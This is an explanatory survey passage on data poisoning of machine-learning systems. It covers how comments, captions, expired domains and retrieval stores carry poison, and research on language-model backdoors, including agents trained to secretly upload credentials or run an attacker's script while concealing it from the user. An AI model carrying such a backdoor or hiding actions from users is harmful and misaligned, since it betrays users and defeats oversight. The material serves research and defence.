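# Data poisoning across text, images and audio, and how well it can be detected

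## How data enters a machine-learning system and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a machine-learning system learns from or looks up. A machine-learning model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Someone who can add or change a few of those examples can therefore influence the finished model without touching its code. The examples include web pages, captioned photographs and sound recordings, and many come from people the developer has never met.

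Spam filters were among the earliest targets. They learn from the messages that users mark as junk, so a spammer who packs junk mail with ordinary words can push a filter towards blocking legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) dates the first poisoning attacks in the research literature to 2006. Those attacks relied on rules of thumb, each designed for one security program. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that an attacker could calculate a harmful training example instead of guessing at one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in an image classifier. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

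### From a comment box to a training set

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This phase, called pretraining, is the longest. Some of the text might come from a recipe blog with a comment box under each post. The blog's owner can put anything on the page, and a stranger can put anything in the comment box. Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages, may then save the page. Extraction software reduces it to plain text, and the developer's filters remove pages that look repetitive, badly written or in a foreign language. Nobody needs to label the remaining text, because the model learns by predicting each next piece of text from what came before, and the text itself contains the correct answer. The developer stores the text in files that only employees, hosting firms or an intruder can alter.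 During training, software cuts the text into short units and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item in such a way that similar items lie close together.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment would reach the training data. They detected comment platforms on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release. To avoid harming anyone, they worked on saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites. They replaced the comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs, 37.5 words long on average, and ran extraction and filtering tools that developers have published. Extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Rule-based filters passed 28.8 percent of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and a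 quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the pages still left, so 5.5 percent passed all three. Multiplying the rates for comment detection, extraction and filtering gives 0.13 percent, or roughly one success in 750 attempts if the attacker tries pages at random.

Any single comment is unlikely to succeed, but an attacker can post many. In the pretraining experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To land that many, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts, most of which would fail because the page has no comment box. If the attacker skipped those pages, the same figures imply about 6,300 comments. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate counts every page with a comment platform, even if the site requires a login or a moderator deletes the post. Attackers can also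 place text on other people's pages through paid advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found these useless for poisoning because an advertisement's main content never reaches the scraped text.

### A captioned photograph and a labelled recording

A model that learns to connect images with text treats a picture's caption as its correct description. A photographer who posts a picture captioned "a dog on the beach", or anyone who can edit the page, therefore controls both the image and the text in that training example. In other collections, paid annotators or online volunteers supply the labels, and they can mislabel a picture even if they can't change it. Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who poisoned Google's image search by labelling pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers". The compilers of a dataset can alter anything they store. Some store only web addresses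 and captions, so whoever controls an address can later replace the picture.

An encoder, itself a trained network, converts the stored picture into an embedding that the rest of the model can use. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe systems with separate encoders for images, sound and text, whose outputs the model then merges. These encoders have often already been trained on other data, and the model inherits their weaknesses. An encoder's supplier can therefore also damage the model.

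The sound and the label of a recording may well come from different people. Suppose a volunteer says "stop" into a phone for a collection of voice commands. The volunteer controls the sound, including any background noise. A transcriber types the label and could type "go" instead. The collection's maintainers bundle the clips into an archive, and anyone with write access to it, or to a copy that others download, can replace a file. Before training, software commonly converts each clip into a spectrogram, a table of how strong each pitch is at each moment. An attacker does not need access to this step but must plan for it, because a tone that the conversion discards has no effect on the model.

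Developers normally run training themselves, unless they hire someone else to do it. Attackers have more difficulty gaining access at later stages of the process. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts pretraining text, which anyone on the web can reach, with the later phases, where an attacker needs access to some part of the training or deployment pipeline. That access may be easier to get than it sounds, because outside contractors often supply the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that adversaries infiltrate these contractors.

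### A document in a retrieval store

Some systems also search a collection of documents before they answer. For example, a company's chatbot might search internal pages to answer questions about travel expenses. After an employee writes or edits the expenses page, a scheduled program copies it, cuts it into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and saves the passages and embeddings in a store. When someone asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding, fetches the passages with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model with the question.

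Retrieval poisoning means planting or altering a document in such a store. Anyone who can edit a source document can attempt it, as can the store's administrators. If the store takes in web pages, any stranger can too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, poisons a public page and waits for a system to retrieve it. The attack does not change the model's weights. The poison can work as soon as it is in the store, and deleting the document removes it. Poison in training data is harder to remove because deleting the document after training leaves the weights unchanged. For pretraining data, Graf and colleagues note that the remedy may be to retrain from scratch.

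### What attackers want and what they change

An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier in which misleading training examples rotate the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs, increasing errors overall. Developers can notice this fairly easily because they test a model on held-out examples before relying on it. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong about chosen inputs or classes, such as one particular stop sign, without needing a trigger, and the model performs normally on everything else. A backdoor causes errors only when a trigger appears in the input, so the model still recognizes stop signs when the trigger is absent.

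The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues is the classic demonstration of a backdoor. They took a US dataset of 8,612 images, added a yellow square about the size of a sticky note to the stop signs in some of them, and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network averaged 89.3 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained on unaltered data, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. It classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

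Their attacker had more power than most poisoners because he ran the training and could change its settings. The poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, was also not especially low. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, they report success when backdoored images made up 10 percent of the training set, or about 6,000 images. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers for other media, including a fixed sentence or a grammatical pattern in text and background noise in audio.

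Changing labels is the crudest way to achieve any of these goals. The yellow-square attack changes both the content and the label. A person who compares each example with its label has a fair chance of catching either attack. Clean-label poison passes that check because the label is correct and the content looks ordinary. In feature collision, one type of clean-label attack, the attacker starts with a correctly labelled speed-limit sign and adjusts its pixels slightly until the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as the stop sign that the attacker wants misread. A model fine-tuned on this picture then classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The method depends heavily on knowing the encoder. Cinà and colleagues report that it weakens when the attacker has to guess which encoder the victim uses, and that it may fail when training also changes the encoder.

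### The attacker's problem as a formula

Researchers commonly write poisoning as a two-level optimisation, one problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; A(\theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains on a mixture of clean data $D$ and poison $D_p$ to find the parameters $\theta^{\star}$ that minimise the training error $\mathcal{L}$. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who chooses the poison from the set $\Phi$ of feasible changes to maximise the trained model's score $A$. For general degradation, the score is the model's error on clean held-out examples. For targeted poisoning and backdoors, the score is high when the model makes the intended mistake but behaves well everywhere else, which keeps the attack hidden.

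The attacker never sets $\theta$ directly, so measuring exactly how well a candidate poison works requires training a model on it, which takes a lot of compute. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains a model on the current poison, improves the poison against that model, and repeats.

Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This boundary shifts smoothly when one training example moves a little, so they could compute which way to move it. They copied an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and altered its pixels step by step in the direction that raised the error. In the runs they show, adding one such image to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, well above the error with the wrong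 label alone. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training data and algorithm, which they call generally unrealistic, though an attacker could substitute similar data. Large neural networks are far harder to attack this way, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether poisoning meant to raise the overall error could seriously harm them in practice. Many backdoor attacks skip the optimisation and add a fixed trigger to the data.

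### Altering a single input

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter a single input when the model is used, for example by adding imperceptible noise to a photograph. In Jain and colleagues' formulation, the model's parameters stay fixed while the attacker searches for a change to the input, below a set size, that produces a wrong output. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish the two attacks by access, since poisoning assumes access to the training set and altering an input does not. A backdoor attack involves both steps, because the attacker first poisons the training data and later presents the trigger in an input. Poisoning the data first gives the attacker more choice of trigger. Someone who wants to fool an unpoisoned network with a sticker has to design it around the network's existing errors,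 while Gu and colleagues could choose a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

### Two questions for a defender

A defender can use hashes and signatures, which are short values computed from a file, to check whether data has changed since someone vouched for it. They would reveal that someone had swapped a dog photograph after the dataset's compilers recorded its hash. They would not flag the comment on the recipe blog, because it was already on the page when the crawler arrived.

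Statistical detectors check the data itself, regardless of who vouched for it, by looking for patterns that suggest poisoning in the examples or their embeddings. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 recordings in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned, a poison rate of 1 percent, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its recall is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 5 percent, but only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged recordings are poisoned, and 10 poisoned ones go unflagged into training. If only 10 recordings were poisoned, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 500 clean ones.

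Such rates also depend on the attack used. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against patch triggers like the yellow square, eleven against triggers that fit naturally into the scene, such as sunglasses on a face, and none against optimised clean-label attacks that aim to degrade a model's overall performance.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to evade it, is even harder to defend against. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number, and represents this attacker by adding to the two-level formula a limit on how detectable the poison may be. In an older adaptive attack, the attacker places several poisoned examples close together so that none looks isolated, which defeats filters that discard outliers (examples far from all others). The adaptive attacks in the 2022 survey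 tended to break the same few backdoor defences, so the other defences had been tested mostly against attackers who did not try to evade them.

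## Poisoned documents in language-model training

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of the tokens would have to plant 12 million for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

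In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant the simple backdoors they tried did not grow in proportion to the training data.

### Gibberish after a trigger

The team pretrained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter and did separate runs of the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and corpus size. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

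The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. An attacker would gain little from this beyond making a model useless on certain inputs. The team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

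To measure it they used perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about each next token in a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Coherent text has low perplexity and random text has very high perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets of continuations. They judged that an increase of 50 was enough for the text to deteriorate noticeably.

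With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed, so the threshold lies somewhere between the two. The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in training at every size, after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. The timing was most consistent across sizes in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

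The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, even though its poison rate was more than twenty times lower. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the largest corpus, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

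### Spreading the poison out

Pretraining a large model many times is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming the training of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released intermediate versions and training data. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version and a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The attack success rate again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, across poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. The model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

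The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on how they were spread across training batches. The model's weights change once per batch, and when poison filled a larger part of each poisoned batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. The team guesses that the model has to change its weights in response to poison a certain number of times, so packing many examples into one batch wastes most of them. In one test using batches that contained only poison, it took four batches to create a strong backdoor, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. Four batches were enough whether the model was a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through its original training. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered across batches, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

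### Poison in fine-tuning data

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. For each poisoned example, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack required.

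They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the German-language backdoor. The attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the largest. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

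An automated search for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5-turbo results produced

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 1. Solving for $\beta$ shows that the number required for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would look similar over the range they tested, so this describes their data and shouldn't be stretched to datasets thousands of times larger.

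A harder behaviour can need many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model from the openly released Qwen3 family to work as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, in this case running commands on a computer. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent ran the command the user wanted and a second that uploaded the user's credentials, but mentioned only the first in its reply.

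The 161 training runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90 percent, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend with the proportion of poisoned data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues, although a fourfold range of clean data is a much weaker test than a hundredfold one.

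Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples ended with attack success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent. Clean data also helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often ran the hidden command without any trigger, which a user would probably notice. Of the models that acquired the backdoor, 31 of 36 almost never ran the command without the trigger when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean examples.

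### Whether later training removes it

A developer who unknowingly trains on poison usually continues with clean data, which can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 further batches of clean pretraining data. The attack success rate started near 100 percent in all the models and fell slowly, at speeds that differed with the arrangement of the poison. The team drew no conclusion about why, because they had only three arrangements to compare. In the Llama experiments, the success rate fell to almost zero when all the poison came at the start and 100,000 clean examples followed.

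Souly and colleagues also simulated the safety training that commercial models receive. Since answering in German stood in for bad behaviour, the safety examples were German questions with English answers. A hundred of these brought the attack's success rate below 30 percent in the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the examples trained the model directly against the hidden behaviour. Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which might also weaken a backdoor that unlocks such requests, but they have no obvious reason to write training examples against a behaviour that nobody suspects. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 72 models would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and they list this as an open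 question.

Graf and colleagues studied a subtler kind of poison that needs no trigger. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text praising one company over a competitor, then measured how often the models chose the favoured company. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the largest model (about 52 million poisoned tokens) chose it 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the smallest (about 2.6 million) chose it 18.6 points more often. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data cut the gap to 2.6 points in the largest model and 7.4 in the smallest, so it removed a larger share of the effect from the largest.

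Their results before fine-tuning also fit the idea that the absolute amount of poison matters. Their reported poison rates work out to roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens for the 65-million-parameter model and roughly 280,000 for a 709-million-parameter model, whose poison rate was ten times lower. The smaller model shifted by 9.5 points and the larger by 11.1 points.

### A backdoor that runs commands

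*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu and colleagues, is a much more demanding test of survival. They tested whether someone who can only add documents to the pretraining corpus could make a finished agent run a harmful command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a single memorised command gives them continuing control over the victim's machine.

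The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 percent was poisoned. Post-training used only clean data. The models were trained first on about 144,000 worked examples (half of the main mixture was command-line tasks), then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests, and finally on 200 command-line tasks, with their attempts scored automatically.

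The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Employees of that company would type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning. The backdoor worked equally well on paths from the poisoned training documents and on paths that appeared nowhere in them, so the model had evidently learned the general pattern.

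They also compared two ways of writing the poison. In the first, documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. In the second, documents of many ordinary kinds mentioned as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. The second worked far better. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, it produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 3.2 percent for imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but contains nothing to correct what looks like background knowledge. That would also explain the difference from the simulated safety training on Pythia, where the clean examples directly contradicted the backdoor.

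For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the attack success rate in 32 tries averaged 30.2 percent after pretraining, ranging from 1.3 to 85 percent across three seeds. It rose to 92.0 percent after training on the worked examples, then stayed between 91 and 93 percent. The rate probably rose because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. A developer who tested for the backdoor right after pretraining could therefore have badly underestimated it. General tests would not have revealed it either, because the finished models never produced the harmful command on ordinary command-line prompts, and their benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

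### One try and thirty-two tries

Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7 percent is the share of prompts that produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. They argue that this measure suits the threat because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The chance that a single try succeeds is considerably lower.

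| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three seeds, at a poison rate of 0.1 percent or 100 million tokens. In the run where the rare string worked best, a single try succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, and at least one of 32 tries succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, or about 73 percent for that run. The measured figure was lower because the successes came disproportionately from a minority of prompts, and most prompts never led the model to produce the command.

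The larger models were more vulnerable on every measure. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the difference comes from the model, not the data. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite after fine-tuning, but the two experiments used different kinds of poison, different post-training and mostly different model sizes. Individual runs also varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent depending on the seed.

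### Smaller amounts of poison

One hundred million tokens is about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, but could run only one seed for each. The table compares their 4-billion-parameter results with the gibberish experiment. The first rare-string row uses a single run, which is why its result is higher than the three-seed average.

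| Behaviour and trigger | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13-billion-parameter model | 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.00016% | Worked in all three runs |
| Harmful command, rare string | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% in 32 tries |
| Harmful command, rare string | 10 million (50,000 documents) | 0.01% | 0.8% in 32 tries |
| Harmful command, rare string | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 tries |
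| Harmful command, ordinary trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% in 32 tries |
| Harmful command, ordinary trigger | 50,000 (250 documents) | 0.00005% | 0.0% in 32 tries |

With 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment, the backdoor barely survived. It worked in about 22 of 32,000 tries, or 0.07 percent. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so these successes probably aren't accidents, but an attacker could hardly rely on them. Twenty times as much poison worked slightly less often, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the noise of single runs.

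With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues' attack failed completely in all five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers. This does not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because the experiments differed in two ways. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as 250 of the gibberish documents. Their backdoor also had to persist through three stages of post-training, which the gibberish backdoor did not go through.

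At 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that the ordinary trigger failed with 50,000 tokens and nearly always worked with 100 million. The threshold could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. In the smaller models, 2,500 documents had no effect by the end of post-training, which hints that the threshold is well above 50,000 tokens.

### What "near-constant" means for harder attacks

There is good evidence that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents if the behaviour, the style of poison and the training method stay the same, so adding clean data does little to protect the model. This held across a more than fortyfold range of corpus sizes in pretraining and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues got a compatible result with a different behaviour.

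The 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish may not be enough to implant other behaviours. Anthropic, in its summary of the work with the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and writing gibberish is about as easy a behaviour as a model could learn. The hidden upload took at least 750 fine-tuning examples, compared with 50 to 90 for switching to German, although the two experiments also used different models, training methods and criteria for success. Nobody has yet shown how the number of documents needed to implant a harmful command changes as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues' smaller runs provide a little evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In those runs, 50,000 documents gave 20.8 percent success in 32 tries for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens,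 and 0.8 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Either dilution or the variation between seeds could explain the difference.

Neither pretraining experiment tested the number of poisoned documents separately from their length. Graf and colleagues' planted comments were so short that 250 of them would contain only about 9,400 words. If the attack also depends on the amount of text, it would take far more than the estimated 190,000 attempted comments to deliver enough poison for a backdoor.

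Extrapolating to larger models is also uncertain. The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters and the largest agent had 4 billion, and Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude bigger. They expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in all of their main experiments. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on three model sizes. Production models also go through much longer post-training, and some developers train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. The effect of that extra stage on poison is unknown.

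### Filters and rewriting

Both teams put the poison directly into the training files. Neither studied how an outsider would get it there or tested whether a developer's filters would have removed it. Hu and colleagues argue that filtering would be difficult in their case, since the effective documents read like normal technical writing and the ordinary trigger contains no strange characters to search for. They add that if a small amount of poison is enough, a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Both points are plausible, though their own results at low poison rates weaken the second. A filter that removed 99.5 percent of the poison from a corpus with 100 million poisoned tokens would leave 500,000, and at that level the rare-string attack almost never worked.

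Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, so a developer who rewrites the whole corpus might well stop the attack that needed only 250 documents. About two thirds of the false claims about companies survived, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim. The documents that Hu and colleagues found most effective also work by stating something as a fact, and might survive for the same reason, but nobody has reported testing them.

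### Poison meant to make the whole model worse

Some people want to damage models in general, without any trigger. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people who work in AI development started a campaign called Poison Fountain in January 2026 with this aim. They ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information, hoping that crawlers will collect the pages and that models trained on them will become less accurate.

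The finding about 250 documents lends this plan little support. Souly and colleagues designed their poison to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, and it did. For general damage, the share of the corpus does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law,

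$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. If a campaign produces a fixed amount of poison, then $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the corpus grows, and the damage shrinks with it. With $a = 1$, a corpus ten times larger would suffer a tenth of the damage.

In theory, the decline could be even steeper. Small changes to a well-trained model barely raise its error. Halder and colleagues prove that if the error varies smoothly, a small amount of poison moves the model in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the damage grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poison quarters the harm. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so this simple account doesn't hold. They think this is because language contains many rare but informative examples. The fitted constants also changed with model size and length of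 training, so the law can't readily be used to predict the damage to a commercial model.

There is no known published measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a trained model. Its pages would have to contribute 260 million tokens, after the developer had removed duplicates and low-quality text, to make up even 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token corpus. A campaign that repeated one specific false claim might need far fewer. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences with a few hundred thousand tokens, though most of that effect disappeared from their larger models after fine-tuning.

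## Expired web domains in image datasets

A campaign like Poison Fountain depends on crawlers collecting its pages and developers keeping them. An attacker targeting a large image dataset, by contrast, can often know beforehand which pages it draws on, because the compilers publish the web address of every picture. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how many of those addresses an outsider could take over, and at what cost. They asked whether an outsider could get poison into a real dataset at all, whereas most earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data and had studied the effects.

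### Lists instead of pictures

LAION-400M, a dataset from the non-profit research group LAION, is a table of 408 million image web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever it returns. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced a successor with more than five billion image-caption pairs, describes img2dataset, a free program that can download 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one computer.

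Size is one reason to publish a list of links instead of the images themselves. CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, needs 450 terabytes for the images and 3 terabytes for the basic table, according to the download instructions from DataComp, the project behind it. CommonPool's compilers wrote in *DataComp* (2023) that the dataset was too large for them to offer an archived copy.

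Copyright and privacy are also reasons to distribute only links, since compilers then do not distribute other people's photographs. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. A LAION author replied that the website was responsible, because the compilers "are not hosting any of these images".

The weakness is that domain names are leased, and anyone can buy one once its owner stops renewing it. Suppose a kennel club's website had 500 dog photographs on it when LAION compiled its list. The club closes, the name lapses and a stranger registers it. The stranger can return any picture from those 500 addresses, and anyone who later downloads the dataset receives the stranger's pictures with the club's captions. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the new owner can obtain a valid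 certificate, as Carlini and colleagues did for domains they bought.

This attack is called split-view poisoning because the dataset's compilers and its later users see different content at the same address. The attacker cannot change captions or add rows to the dataset's table, and people who downloaded the images earlier keep their clean copies. But the attacker does not need to know when the next person will download the images.

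### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that speculators already held. They worked out how many pictures an attacker with $1,000 could control by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar first. The table gives their percentages for six of the datasets, with approximate numbers of pictures calculated from those percentages.

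| Dataset (year) | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% (6.7 million) | 0.01% (230,000) | 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% (11 million) | 0.10% (750,000) | 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% (2.9 million) | 0.05% (200,000) | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% (34,000) | 0.08% (2,600) | 29 |
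| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% (4,500) | 0.61% (610) | 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% (3,900) | 0.32% (190) | 15 |

Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, but these datasets are so small that an attacker who bought the domains would control few images. The newer COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that cost under 1,000 dollars in total. Its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the domains they recorded first had time to expire.

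The team estimated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In the caption of their cost chart, they claim only that this is "often" the price. For LAION-400M, 0.01 percent is about 41,000 images.

### Who still downloads the pictures

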